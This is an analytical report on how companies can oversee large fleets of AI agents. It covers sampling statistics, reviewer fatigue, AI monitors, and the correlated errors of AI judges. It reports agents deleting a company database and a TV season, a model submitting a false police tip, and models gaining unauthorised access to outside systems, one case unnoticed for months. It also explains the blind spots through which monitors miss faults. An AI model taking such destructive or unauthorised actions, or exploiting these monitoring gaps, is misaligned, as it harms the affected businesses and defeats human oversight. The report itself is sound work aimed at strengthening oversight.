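The damage depended on whether anyone could reverse the deletion. PocketOS's hosting company, Railway, at first indicated that it couldn't recover the data, but by April 27 it had restored apparently all of it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). A television production may have fared worse. An agent reportedly wiped a finished season, so the show could not air, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*.

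Railway then made all deletions wait 48 hours. Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that customers who deleted a database through the company's website already had 48 hours to change their minds, but deletions requested by software had taken effect immediately.

A window like this gives a later review something to work with. If people can reverse any action for $w$ hours and the detection lag is $D$ hours, the number of permanent faults is

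$$rp \times (D-w)$$

when $D$ is longer than $w$, and zero otherwise. Take the fleet with 1,000 faults an hour and a sampling fraction of 0.1%, where $D$ averages 25 hours. With no window, all 25,000 faults are permanent. A 12-hour window reduces this to about 13,000, and a 48-hour window to almost none, provided that the staff can find and reverse 25,000 faults in the time left. For this fleet, adding the 48-hour window would do far more good than reading a hundred times as many actions.

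Many actions cannot be undone. Nobody can take back a message once a customer has read it, or a secret once a stranger has copied it. A company can delay some of these actions, but then it gives up part of the speed that made agents attractive.

### Faults that go unnoticed for months

Customers notice the outage when an agent deletes a database, but a fault that causes no visible disruption can go undetected for a very long time. On July 18, 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic had assigned the model to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected webpages. The police knew nothing about the tip until Anthropic told them 81 days later. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received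 "false homicide tip"* (2026) dates that notice to October 7.

The tip seems to have done little harm, because the website's records had it marked as spam and nobody had forwarded it to the police. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact of the known cases of this and similar behaviour as minimal. But in Philadelphia, the recipient's handling of tips limited the harm. If an investigator had received the tip in July and spent a week on it, a review in October would have come too late to prevent the wasted work.

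Another Anthropic case took even longer to find. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which the company's models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. Anthropic found three of them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. The fourth, from January, was in a set of transcripts that the scan missed and Anthropic identified only in August, so it went undetected for at least six months. Reading more of the original 141,000 transcripts would not have revealed it sooner, because it wasn't among them.

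### Faults that nobody specified in advance

Automatic limits stop only what someone decided beforehand to block. A limit on payment size won't stop an agent from paying the right amount to the wrong supplier. An hourly limit on form submissions would have let a single false murder tip through.

Knight's history supports this objection. In October 2011, one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to produce real price quotes, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight restricted that system to market hours, made it stop quoting after a trade, and added a check of the test data to a list. The SEC criticised these changes because they were designed only to prevent a repeat of the same problem. The changes did not address the router that failed ten months later.

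But some limits work without anyone knowing the cause of the fault. A cap on the firm's total exposure would have stopped the router whether the fault came from old code, test data or something unforeseen. Knight had set a $2 million limit for the account where the unwanted positions built up, but no automatic control enforced it. The positions eventually reached about $6.65 billion, counting both purchases and sales. At a steady pace, they would have passed $2 million in about a second. A limit that low might have interrupted legitimate trading, but even a $100 million limit would have taken effect within a minute.

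A company could set similar caps on how much money its agents may spend or how many files they may delete before a person approves more. If a $20,000 cap on payments resets every hour and nobody responds for 25 hours, the agents can lose $500,000. They can lose only $20,000 if the cap stays in force until someone lifts it.

Caps on totals are good at stopping sudden surges but bad at revealing faults that occur at normal volume. The fleet in the earlier example takes 100,000 actions in an ordinary hour, and 1,000 of them are wrong. If the faulty payments are about as large as the correct ones, the totals look normal and no cap takes effect. Someone has to read individual actions to discover that some payments are going to the wrong suppliers.

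The objection holds for many faults, and later sampling remains useful for those. A random sample of the actions that passed every check shows how often faults get through, and if it contains an unfamiliar fault, the company can write a new check for it. Reviewers can also sample blocked actions to see whether the limits are stopping too much legitimate work. Rule 15c3-5 also provides for later review. It requires firms to give surveillance staff immediate reports of completed trades and to review the effectiveness of their controls at least once a year.

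Sampling can be worthwhile even when it is slow. In the example of the rare fault, the fleet commits one an hour, and a sampled review stops it after about 1,024 faults. Without review, the fleet would commit 8,760 in a year, so sampling prevents almost nine-tenths of them. That is a good result if each fault is a small overcharge that the company can refund, but a terrible one if each is a deleted database. To achieve it, reviewers must read about 100 actions an hour, day and night, for the six weeks it takes on average to find one of the faults.

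## What happens when activity grows faster than reviewers can read?

If a fleet's activity grows while its reviewers read the same number of actions, the company can still estimate the fleet's fault rate just as precisely, but it catches a shrinking share of the faults and has too few reviews to judge each kind of work separately. Hiring more reviewers helps only so much, because a fleet can grow a thousandfold much more easily than a review team can. Reviewers who hurry to keep up may also miss more of the faults in the actions they read, though there are few good measurements of this for AI agents.

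### The same 1,000 reviews at every size

Suppose reviewers read 1,000 randomly chosen actions a month and recognise every fault they read, and 0.1% of the fleet's actions are faulty.

| Actions in the month | Sampling fraction | Faults | Expected number caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1% | 100 | 1 |
| 1 million | 0.1% | 1,000 | 1 |
| 10 million | 0.01% | 10,000 | 1 |
| 100 million | 0.001% | 100,000 | 1 |

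The standard error of the estimated rate is about 0.1 percentage points in every row. The expected number of faults caught also stays at one, while the number missed rises from 99 to 99,999. Reviewers would have to read a million actions in the busiest month to keep catching one fault in 100.

People who defend very small sampling fractions are therefore right that a small sample can estimate the error rate. A company needs nothing more if it only wants to know whether its agents make fewer errors than its staff did.

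But someone has to repair the faults, and the work of repairing them depends on their total number. Suppose a company can put right at most $K$ faults a month. To show with a clean sample that $N$ actions contain no more than that, it has to rule out fault rates above $K/N$. By the rule of three, this takes

$$n=\frac{3N}{K}$$

reviews. Dividing by $N$ gives a sampling fraction of $3/K$, whatever the size of the fleet. If the company can repair 1,000 faults, it has to review 0.3% of all actions, which means 300 clean reviews for 100,000 actions and 300,000 for 100 million. So a company with a fixed capacity for repairs does need to keep up its sampling fraction.

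The estimate in the table is also imprecise. If the reviewers find one fault in their 1,000 actions, the 95% confidence interval for the fault rate runs from about 0.0025% to 0.56%. That means between 3 and 560 faults in 100,000 actions, or between 2,500 and 560,000 in 100 million.

Missed faults matter most when nobody can reverse them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used the company's Claude model to classify 998,481 actions that customers' agents had requested, and 0.8% appeared irreversible. At that rate, a fleet's 100 million actions would include 800,000 such actions, and a random sample of 1,000 from the full 100 million would catch about eight of them.

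### One rate for the whole fleet

A low overall fault rate can hide a high one in part of the fleet's work. By the rule of three, 3,000 clean reviews rule out an overall rate above 0.1%. Suppose the fleet runs four versions of its agents, does ten kinds of task and uses five tools, which makes 200 combinations. If they are equally common, each gets about 15 reviews, which rule out only rates above 18% even if all are clean. A combination that fails 2% of the time, 20 times the overall limit, would show no faults in 15 reviews about three times in four.

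To rule out a fault rate of 0.1% for each combination with 95% confidence, reviewers need 3,000 clean reviews of each, or 600,000 in total. In practice they would need more, because a combination with a true rate of 0.05%, half the limit, has a 78% chance of producing at least one fault in 3,000 reviews, and reviewers would then have to keep reading to clear it. Combinations over the limit could also pass by chance. If all 200 were slightly over, about ten would still look clean. For 95% confidence that no such combination passes, each needs about 8,300 clean reviews, or 1.7 million in total.

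The company could avoid most of this reading by assuming that similar combinations have similar fault rates. That assumption is often sensible, but it would hide a weakness on a single task, such as the Asynq task that Claude Opus 5.5 failed on every run.

### How many people the reading takes

Reading 1,000 sessions at ten minutes each takes 167 hours, or one day for 21 people who read for eight hours without a break. The same team would need 600 working days, well over two years, to do the 600,000 reviews. The company would probably have replaced all four versions by then.

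Reading single actions is quicker, but at one minute each, the million reviews needed to catch one fault in 100 would still keep about 100 people busy for a month. Firms that stopped reading all of their brokers' correspondence in 1998 could at least expect email to grow roughly in line with their staff. Software can read far more than people can, but people still have to check its work.

Ten minutes is also too short to review a long session. A reviewer who spends five seconds on each action can read 120 actions in that time. If sessions grow to 1,200 actions, each takes 100 minutes to review, and the 21 people can read only 100 sessions a day. If the rate of faulty sessions stays the same, the margin of error roughly triples. Growth in activity can therefore also make estimates less precise if it comes from longer sessions and the review team stays the same size.

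Reviewers could save time by reading only part of each session, but they would miss faults that depend on an earlier step.

The longest turns taken by Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, have been getting longer. A turn lasts until the agent stops or a user interrupts it. Anthropic found that the median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the threshold for the longest 0.1% rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. A random sample of 1,000 turns would include, on average, only one above that threshold. Sampling individual actions instead overrepresents agents that take many steps, as Anthropic notes about its own data.

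People also supervise complex work less closely. Anthropic found some form of human involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones. One explanation it gives is that approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

### How much agents now produce

*On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (OpenAI, 2026) describes what may be the largest fleet with published figures. In September 2026, agents running on an unreleased OpenAI model proved that the equations for fluid motion can break down, which settled a famous question. The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents working at once and succeeded about 88 hours after OpenAI launched the first agents. Work on the problem produced 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion tokens of output.

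That is about 8.5 messages a second. Someone who spent ten seconds on each message would need nearly four working years to read them all. Reading the full output at 250 words a minute would take more than 3,000 working years, assuming a token is three-quarters of a word. OpenAI also moved the agents to a newer version of the model partway through, so even this four-day record mixes versions.

Nobody had to read all of this to trust the result, because software checked a formal version of the proof. But that check can't show whether an agent did something improper along the way. OpenAI says it monitored and isolated the agents throughout. Most of the messages were probably not actions of the kind that matters to a company's customers, so this run shows more about how much text a fleet can produce than about how much harm it could do.

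Everyday use is growing quickly too. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August its research organisation was getting 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Before June, the agents had worked fewer total hours than the people. If it took 20 minutes to read the record of an hour of agent work, the researchers would need their entire working day to read all of it.

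These researchers intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. But that figure doesn't measure how many faults remained in work that looked finished.

Agent work is very unevenly spread among users. According to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work*, the heaviest 1% of the company's own daily users regularly generated more than 60 hours of agent work a day by June 2026. Even if reading through that work took only a tenth as long as the work itself, each of them would have more than six hours of reading a day.

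Code review is already under strain. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude Code produces 2.6 million commits (saved sets of changes) a week on the code-hosting site GitHub. Reading them at one minute each would take more than 1,000 people working full time. Those commits belong to many users, but human review has also become the bottleneck within a single company, Anthropic, as Claude writes more of its code.

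Fleets could become much larger. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimate that the computing hardware produced over the next two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents on today's most capable models. The estimate is of hardware capacity, which could grow more slowly if data center construction is delayed.

### Approval fatigue and the skills of overseers

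Many systems ask a person to approve an agent's actions before it takes them. With enough requests, people stop paying close attention to what they are approving, which is known as approval fatigue. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that "oversight degrades the overseer" because working with agents for long periods also weakens the attention, critical judgement and knowledge of the job that people need to oversee them.

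Some parts of the position paper have much better support than others. It draws on decades of automation research, which found that people accept wrong suggestions from automated systems and tend to agree with a system's decision if they see it before making their own. It also cites research on experienced developers overseeing coding agents, who treated an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests.

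The evidence that overseers lose their skills is less direct. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. They call this initial evidence, and it concerns writing, not reviewing. They also describe a possible feedback loop in which tired people approve too easily, developers train agents on those approvals, and the agents learn to produce work that is easy to approve. The hypothesis is plausible, but they don't present a measurement of the whole loop.

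They consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They answer that a search engine returns results for someone to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that someone has to authorise while a longer plan is under way. That is a good reason to expect adaptation to be harder, but it doesn't show that people can't adapt.

Companies that build agents also worry about fatigue. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Perplexity identify approval fatigue as a core vulnerability. Eric Brandwine, a vice president at Amazon Security, says that people who repeatedly approve agents' actions start well but soon do a poor job. Hembree (2026), in *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing*, notes that Amazon also has a commercial reason to want fewer human checks, because the checks slow down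 the agents it wants customers to run. These informed opinions come without figures for how many faults people miss.

Approving actions in advance is also a different job from reading a sample afterwards. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) treat auditing after the fact as a separate practice from monitoring agents in real time. An auditor doesn't hold up the agent's work and may have no personal stake in approving it, so there should be less pressure to hurry. But auditing may be even more monotonous. Each of the 21 reviewers reads about 48 sessions a day, so if 0.1% of sessions are faulty, each reviewer sees a real fault about once a month. Mitchell and colleagues argue that people lose the ability to engage with systems that rarely need them, which suggests that the reviewers' attention would suffer.

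### What people do under load

In Anthropic's data on Claude Code, new users let the agent run without approving any of its actions in about 20% of sessions, and this rises to over 40% by their 750th session. Experienced users also interrupt the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic concludes that experienced users have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary. This seems reasonable, though the drop in approvals could also be a sign of fatigue, and the data don't measure what share of the agent's faults either group catches.

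Computer security offers an example of people receiving far more than they can read. A 2023 report from the security company Vectra, quoted in a blog post by Changkun, said that security teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day and ignored 67% of them because of fatigue from false alarms. The figure comes from a vendor and doesn't measure how well the teams judged the remaining alerts.

We still lack a measurement of the share of faults in agents' actions that a reviewer recognises after 10, 50 or 200 reviews. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, proposes a human study to measure this and believes it would be the first for agents' actions. In the meantime, Turan has simulated a reviewer who judges perfectly up to a set number of reviews, then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further review, to a minimum of 20%.

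The simulation used 125 actions by coding agents, most of them chosen to be hard to judge. Software scored the risk of each action and sent the riskier ones to the reviewer. When the reviewer tired after 25 reviews, sending all 125 actions let 57% of the dangerous ones through. Sending only the riskiest 64% let 42% through, because the reviewer wasted less attention on safe actions. Turan states that this result follows from the assumed pattern of fatigue and isn't a finding about real people.

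The same assumptions affect a random sample differently, because no software removes the safer actions first. Each additional review still raises the expected number of faults caught, since the reviewer's reliability never falls below 20%. But a reviewer who tires after 25 reviews and reads 125 would recognise only about half of the faults, so the estimated fault rate would be about half the true rate.

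Reading faster creates the same conflict between catching faults and estimating how common they are. Suppose 1% of sessions are faulty, and reviewers recognise 90% of faults when they spend ten minutes on a session but only 60% when they spend five. In a day, the 21 people can read 1,000 sessions carefully and catch nine faults, or read 2,000 quickly and catch 12. Quick reading is better for catching faults, but it gives an estimated fault rate of 0.6%, with a 95% range of roughly 0.3% to 0.9%, which excludes the true rate of 1%. Careful reading gives an estimate of 0.9%, with a wider range that includes the true rate.

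A large team also has to agree on what counts as a fault. Turan had three AI personas judge the 125 actions in place of human reviewers. The cautious persona labelled 45 safe, and the pragmatic one labelled 87 safe. Human reviewers might agree more, especially about ordinary work, but with 21 of them, the estimated fault rate could still depend noticeably on who read which sessions.

The precision formula holds only while the quality of reading stays the same. If reviewers record fewer faults each month as activity grows, the agents may be improving or the reviewers may be tiring, and a company can't tell which from the recorded rate alone. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in agents' output to see whether reviewers catch them. With 100 planted errors, a company could estimate the share of errors its reviewers catch to within about 10 percentage points, provided the planted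 errors are about as hard to spot as real ones.

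## Can AI reviewers read everything and make sampling unnecessary?

AI reviewers, models that read agents' sessions and flag suspected faults, can read almost everything a fleet does. They can catch far more faults than people who read a small sample, but they don't make sampling unnecessary. If a reviewer can't recognise a certain fault, it will miss that fault in every session. Adding more AI reviewers often helps less than expected because they tend to make the same mistakes. People still have to read a sample of the sessions the AI reviewers passed to learn what the reviewers miss.

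### The complete record of US stock trading

Securities regulators already have one system that doesn't rely on sampling. The Consolidated Audit Trail is a database of orders for US-listed shares and options, including every change, cancellation and trade. Grygo, an editor at the trade publication FTF News, traces it to the Flash Crash of 2010, when share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes. The database recorded 109 trillion events in 2022, 116 trillion in 2023 and 154 trillion in 2024, according to the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving an Amendment* (2026).

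The 2024 figure works out to about 600 billion events per trading day. Cloud computing fees were $135 million that year, so each dollar paid for more than a million events. Twenty-nine exchanges and associations currently govern the database. In November 2026 the SEC proposed to take it over, according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026). Under the proposal, exchanges and brokers would keep reporting substantially the same data.

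Software can search this record because the events have a fixed format and regulators can describe many suspicious patterns in advance, such as a trader repeatedly placing large orders and canceling them before they trade. If regulators learn of a new kind of manipulation, they can search old records for it too, but a search finds only the patterns that someone has described.

An agent's session is harder to search because much of it is ordinary language. Whether a payment was a mistake may depend on one sentence in a customer's email, so the software has to interpret the text.

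### OpenAI's reviewer for its coding agents

OpenAI uses a model to read the sessions of coding agents inside the company. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that the system read tens of millions of sessions in its first five months. About 1,000 triggered moderate-severity alerts, many because staff were deliberately testing the system. No real session triggered the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and more serious misbehaviour. In March 2026 the company said the system missed less than 0.1% of traffic, mostly from unusual or local setups.

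If "tens of millions" means 20 million, there was one moderate alert for every 20,000 sessions. Someone who read 1,000 random sessions would have had about a 5% chance of seeing at least one such alert.

On the same assumption, the uncovered 0.1% could amount to 20,000 sessions. They aren't a random selection, and an unusual setup that lacks monitoring may lack other safeguards too. The Anthropic incident that went undetected for at least six months was in transcripts that the company's scan had missed.

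The reviewer also flagged every case that employees had reported separately, and some that they had not reported. This is encouraging, but how much it proves depends on the number of reports. By the rule of three, flagging all of 30 reported cases would rule out a miss rate above about 10%, but only for the kinds of fault that employees notice. It would not provide evidence about faults that both employees and the reviewer overlooked.

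### What complete reading gains

Suppose a fleet produces a million sessions, of which 100 are faulty. People who read 1,000 at random will catch 0.1 faults on average. If an AI reviewer reads every session and flags 90% of the faulty ones and 0.1% of the clean ones, it produces 90 correct alerts and about 1,000 false ones. People who check all of the roughly 1,090 alerts do slightly more reading than before and catch 900 times as many faults, provided they judge the alerts correctly.

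Most of the alerts are still false. If a share $p$ of sessions is faulty, the reviewer recognises a share $s$ of the faults, and it wrongly flags a share $a$ of clean sessions, the share of alerts that are correct is

$$\frac{ps}{ps+(1-p)a}$$

which is about 8% here. The number of alerts also grows with the fleet. At 100 million sessions, people would have to check 109,000 of them, so an AI reviewer makes the volume problem smaller without removing it.

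OpenAI's figures suggest that far fewer alerts are possible. If there were 20 million sessions, its system raised only 50 moderate alerts per million, including any false ones. But a low alert rate isn't necessarily good, since a reviewer that misses most faults also raises few alerts. A high detection rate isn't enough either, because a reviewer can catch every fault by flagging everything, as Mohamed Chahine Ghanem and Baidaa Al-Bander point out in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* They recommend reporting the detection rate and the false-alarm rate together.

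AI reviewers can also shorten the review delay. In the earlier example, a fleet committing 1,000 faults an hour committed 24,000 during a 24-hour delay. If an AI reviewer flagged the problem and someone stopped the agents within 30 minutes, the fleet would commit only about 500. OpenAI hopes a faster version of its system could eventually check actions before agents take them.

### Faults that the reviewer can't recognise

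Reading every session raises the sampling fraction $f$ to 1 but doesn't change $s$, the chance that the reviewer recognises a fault. If $s$ is zero for some kind of fault, the reviewer catches none of those faults, however many sessions it reads.

For example, an AI reviewer that runs on the same model as the invoice agent will probably also read 03/04 on a British invoice as March 4 and approve the payment. It could approve thousands of such payments and report that it had checked every one. A British accountant who looked at any of those invoices would have a good chance of noticing the mistake.

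A reviewer can also miss a fault because it never received the relevant part of the record. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a company that checks web pages for changes. The company excluded 82 of 3,413 addresses because its software might have read only part of the page. For 74 of these, the software had stopped reading exactly at its size limit. An AI reviewer that cuts off long sessions would have the same problem, and its log might still list every session as read.

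### Adding more reviewers

One remedy is to have several AI reviewers read each session and to investigate if any of them raises an alert. How well this works depends on whether the reviewers miss the same faults.

Ghanem and Al-Bander adapt a model that engineers use for backup safety systems, where one cause may disable several components at once. With probability $\gamma$, a fault falls into a blind spot that all the reviewers share, so all of them miss it. Otherwise, each reviewer misses it independently with probability $q$. One reviewer therefore misses a fault with probability $\gamma+(1-\gamma)q$, and all $k$ reviewers miss it with probability

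$$\gamma+(1-\gamma)q^k$$

This has the same form as Chen's model of joint failure, so adding reviewers can't lower the total below $\gamma$.

If three reviewers each miss 10% of faults independently, all three miss the same fault $0.1^3$, or 0.1%, of the time. If 8 of those 10 percentage points come from a shared blind spot, then $\gamma$, the share of faults in the blind spot, is 0.08, and $q$, each reviewer's miss rate on the remaining faults, is about 0.022. All three reviewers then miss about 8% of faults. Out of 10,000 faults, that is about 800 that nobody catches, compared with about 10 if the reviewers miss faults independently.

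| Reviewers | No shared blind spot | Shared blind spot of 1 point | Shared blind spot of 8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 100 | 182 | 804 |
| 3 | 10 | 107 | 800 |
| 10 | 0 | 100 | 800 |

In the last column, the second reviewer catches 196 faults that the first missed, and the third catches only four more. A company that tested each reviewer separately couldn't tell which column applied, because a single reviewer misses 1,000 faults in every column.

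Ghanem and Al-Bander also calculate that a company's internal audit team, using a second agent from the same model family as the agent under audit, would report 5.9% of the faults the first agent missed. This counts only the kinds of fault that leave a trace in the logs. They chose the values behind this figure rather than measuring them. They assume that 90% of misses are shared, so the second agent catches about 10% of what the first missed, and that the team reports 60% of what the second agent catches. When they vary these two assumptions, the result ranges from 2.0% to 15.7%. The calculation helps explain how a shared blind spot works, but a company would have to measure the size of its own.

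### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Software engineers tried to prevent shared mistakes long before AI reviewers existed. In N-version programming, people write several versions of a program separately, and the system can use the answer most versions give. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such versions fail independently.

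Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program from the same specification, and each version had to pass a test of 200 inputs. Knight and Leveson then ran all the versions on a million inputs chosen to resemble real use. Six versions never failed, and the average across all 27 was 700 failures. A group of three versions failed on an input when at least two of its versions did, which happened on about 40 inputs on average.

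This was a large improvement, but if failures had been independent, there would have been at most about 1.5 group failures in a million. The actual rate was more than 20 times that, and Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level.

Critics, mostly from the University of California, Los Angeles, argued that the students would have avoided the shared failures if they had followed a more rigorous process. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* cites a NASA experiment with 20 programs, which also found that failures weren't independent, although its process was close to the one the critics recommended. In the NASA data, a single version failed on about 6,000 inputs in a million, and groups of three failed on about 200. If failures had been independent, groups of three would have failed on at most about 110, so the excess was much smaller than in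 the first experiment.

The student-written programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment often failed on the same input because of different mistakes, sometimes in unrelated parts of the code. AI reviewers may likewise miss the same faults even if they have different weights and make different errors in reasoning. The reviewers have more in common than the students' programs did if they learned from much of the same text or their developers trained them in similar ways.

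### Judges that favour similar models

Much of the evidence on AI reviewers comes from research on AI judges, models that grade other models' answers. Researchers already knew that judges tend to favour their own answers. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) asked whether judges also favour other models that make similar mistakes.

They first needed a measure of similarity that didn't simply reward accuracy. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions even if their errors are independent. Goel and colleagues therefore compare the agreement they observe, $c_{\text{obs}}$, with the agreement they would expect from independent models of the same accuracy, $c_{\text{exp}}$:

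$$\kappa=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}$$

A value of 0 means two models agree only as much as independent models would, and 1 means they agree completely. The measure accounts for which wrong answers the models choose and the probability they give each option.

They then had models answer 8,707 difficult questions twice, with and without multiple-choice options. They used the multiple-choice answers to measure how similar the models were. Nine judges marked the open answers as right or wrong without seeing an answer key.

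Every judge gave higher scores to models more similar to itself, with an average correlation of 0.84 between score and similarity. Part of this reflected accuracy, since the better models were also more similar to the capable judges. After Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the small Qwen model got 41% right on the multiple-choice version and the Llama model got 51%.

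A company that reviews its agents with a similar model should therefore expect the reviewer to be too lenient. The study doesn't show by how much, because marking an exam answer is a different job from finding a fault in a long session. The results are also correlational, and Goel and colleagues accept that they don't prove similarity causes the leniency. To test that, researchers would have to make a model less similar to the judge without making it less capable.

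AI models' mistakes may be growing more alike. Goel and colleagues compared 130 models and found that more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. Kim and colleagues found the same pattern. Harder questions explained little of this trend. If it continues, the reviewers that individually catch the most faults will also be the most likely to miss the same faults as each other.

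### How much nine opinions are worth

The effective sample size used earlier for brokers and agents also applies to reviewers. Kohli (2026) measured it in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* for nine models from seven families, including Claude, Gemini, GPT-4o and DeepSeek.

The judges had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli used 1,000 pairs of sentences and took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth

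$$\frac{9}{1+8\times0.39}\approx2.2$$

independent ones. With two other sets of sentences, the figure was 2.35 and 2.48. Rewording the instructions or reversing the order of the options hardly changed it, and asking the judges to reason step by step reduced it to 1.94.

The panel got 72.0% right, while its best member got 71.8%. Kohli calculated that independent judges with the same individual error rates, voting on items of the same difficulty, would have got about 94%. All nine judges agreed on 319 items and were wrong on 9.1% of them, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. An alert system that treated nine clean verdicts as near-certain proof would therefore greatly understate the chance of error.

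Some of these errors may be reasonable disagreements, because Kohli deliberately included pairs on which people were divided. But even on pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine AI judges were equivalent to only 2.67 independent ones. People also share errors, though less than the models did. Kohli estimated that ten human judges would be equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones.

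Ghanem and Al-Bander use Kohli's result to calculate how large a shared blind spot could be. If each reviewer misses 10% of faults and nine reviewers are worth two independent ones, the blind spot could cover up to 4.6% of faults. It could also be much smaller, because the same correlation fits a model in which faults range gradually from easy to hard and none defeats every possible reviewer. In that model, 0.94% of faults get past all nine reviewers. They credit this point to Taiko Toeda, who replicated their calculations, and note that distinguishing the two models requires tests with at least three reviewers.

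Kohli's data fit the gradual version better. The nine judges had an average error rate of 32%, and their errors had a correlation of 0.39. At those values, a fixed blind spot would make all nine wrong on about 16% of items. If difficulty instead follows a beta distribution, all nine should be wrong on about 4.7% of items and right on about 29%. They were actually all wrong on 5.1% and all right on 29%. Adding reviewers may therefore keep helping, but much more slowly than if their errors were independent.

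### More recent judges

Newer models don't seem to have solved the problem. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 pick the better answer in each of 400 pairs. The three were right 92% of the time on average, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges.

A majority vote reduced the AI judges' error rate from about 8% to 6.7%. If their errors had been independent, it would have fallen to about 1.8%. By comparison, Knight and Leveson's groups of three programs failed about one-eighteenth as often as single programs. On 300 pairs from a safety dataset, the majority vote was right 68% of the time, slightly below the individual models' average of 71%.

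Shared errors can also make a comparison look more certain than it is. Hossain and colleagues had ten smaller judges compare two groups of answers, 100 pairs at a time, which produced 1,000 votes. They found a statistically significant difference in 79% of their simulated samples when they treated every vote as independent, but in 52% when they treated each pair as a single observation. A company that uses a panel of AI reviewers to compare two versions of its agents could make the same mistake.

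### Reviewers from other families

A company could use AI reviewers from other developers, which might detect problems that its own model misses. The evidence on how much this helps is mixed.

*SynthAVE* (2026), which used AI judges to check product labels for online shops, supports the reply. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. The 21 judges were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent ones, but together they did better than any single judge. Giving the same model new instructions helped less than adding a model from a new family.

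In Kohli's study, switching model families made much less difference. Pairs from the same family had a correlation of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for pairs from different families, and each of the three most similar pairs combined models from different developers. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of 0.40 between Gemini models and 0.42 between leading models from different companies.

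To see what these correlations could mean for a fleet, suppose reviewers A and B miss faults with probabilities $p_A$ and $p_B$. The chance that both miss the same fault is

$$p_Ap_B+\rho\sqrt{p_A(1-p_A)\,p_B(1-p_B)}$$

If two reviewers from the same family each miss 10% and the correlation is 0.53, both miss 5.8%. With reviewers from different families and a correlation of 0.34, both miss 4.1%. A second reviewer from the same family is therefore useful in this example, and one from another family is somewhat better, but independent reviewers would both miss only 1%.

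Hossain and colleagues got more variety by combining leading models with weaker, small open models. The two groups' errors had a correlation of only 0.07. Adding five small models to six leading ones made the panel equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, up from 1.9. But its accuracy rose only from 90.0% to 91.5%, which was lower than the 93.3% reached by a panel of just GPT, Claude and Grok.

The formula helps explain why variety isn't enough. Suppose a strong reviewer misses 10% of faults. If the company adds an equally strong reviewer with a correlation of 0.42, both miss 4.8% of faults. If it instead adds a weak reviewer that misses 34% but has a correlation of 0.07, both miss 4.4%. The weak reviewer helps slightly more here, but it is practical only if its false alarms are rare. If it also wrongly flagged 34% of clean sessions, people would have to check about a third of everything the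 fleet did.

### Reviewers with other information

A reviewer can also differ from the agents in what it checks. For example, Khurdi's comparison of databases revealed a forbidden change that reviewers could have missed in the transcript, no matter how many of them read it.

Ghanem and Al-Bander recommend such fixed checks for the facts an audit depends on most. For a purchasing agent, a program could compare each invoice with the order and the delivery record. The program uses no model, so it wouldn't repeat the agent's misreading of a supplier's note. But given the same incomplete data, it could still reach the same wrong conclusion. It might also contain the same mistaken rule, if its programmers and the people who configured the agent had misunderstood the company's policy in the same way.

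These checks could help more than another AI reviewer, but there is less evidence on how much they help. Kohli, Goel and colleagues, and Hossain and colleagues each gave their judges the same material, so their results can't show what separate information would add. Like automatic limits, fixed checks also miss problems they weren't designed to detect. For example, a program that matches invoices to orders won't detect that an agent has been rude to the supplier.

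### Sampling the sessions that AI reviewers passed

A company can't measure what its AI reviewers miss by counting the faults they report, and the same is true of tired human reviewers. Someone who can recognise the missed faults has to read sessions that the AI reviewers didn't flag, and the simplest way to choose those sessions is at random. The company can also use the results to correct the fault rate that the AI reviewers report.

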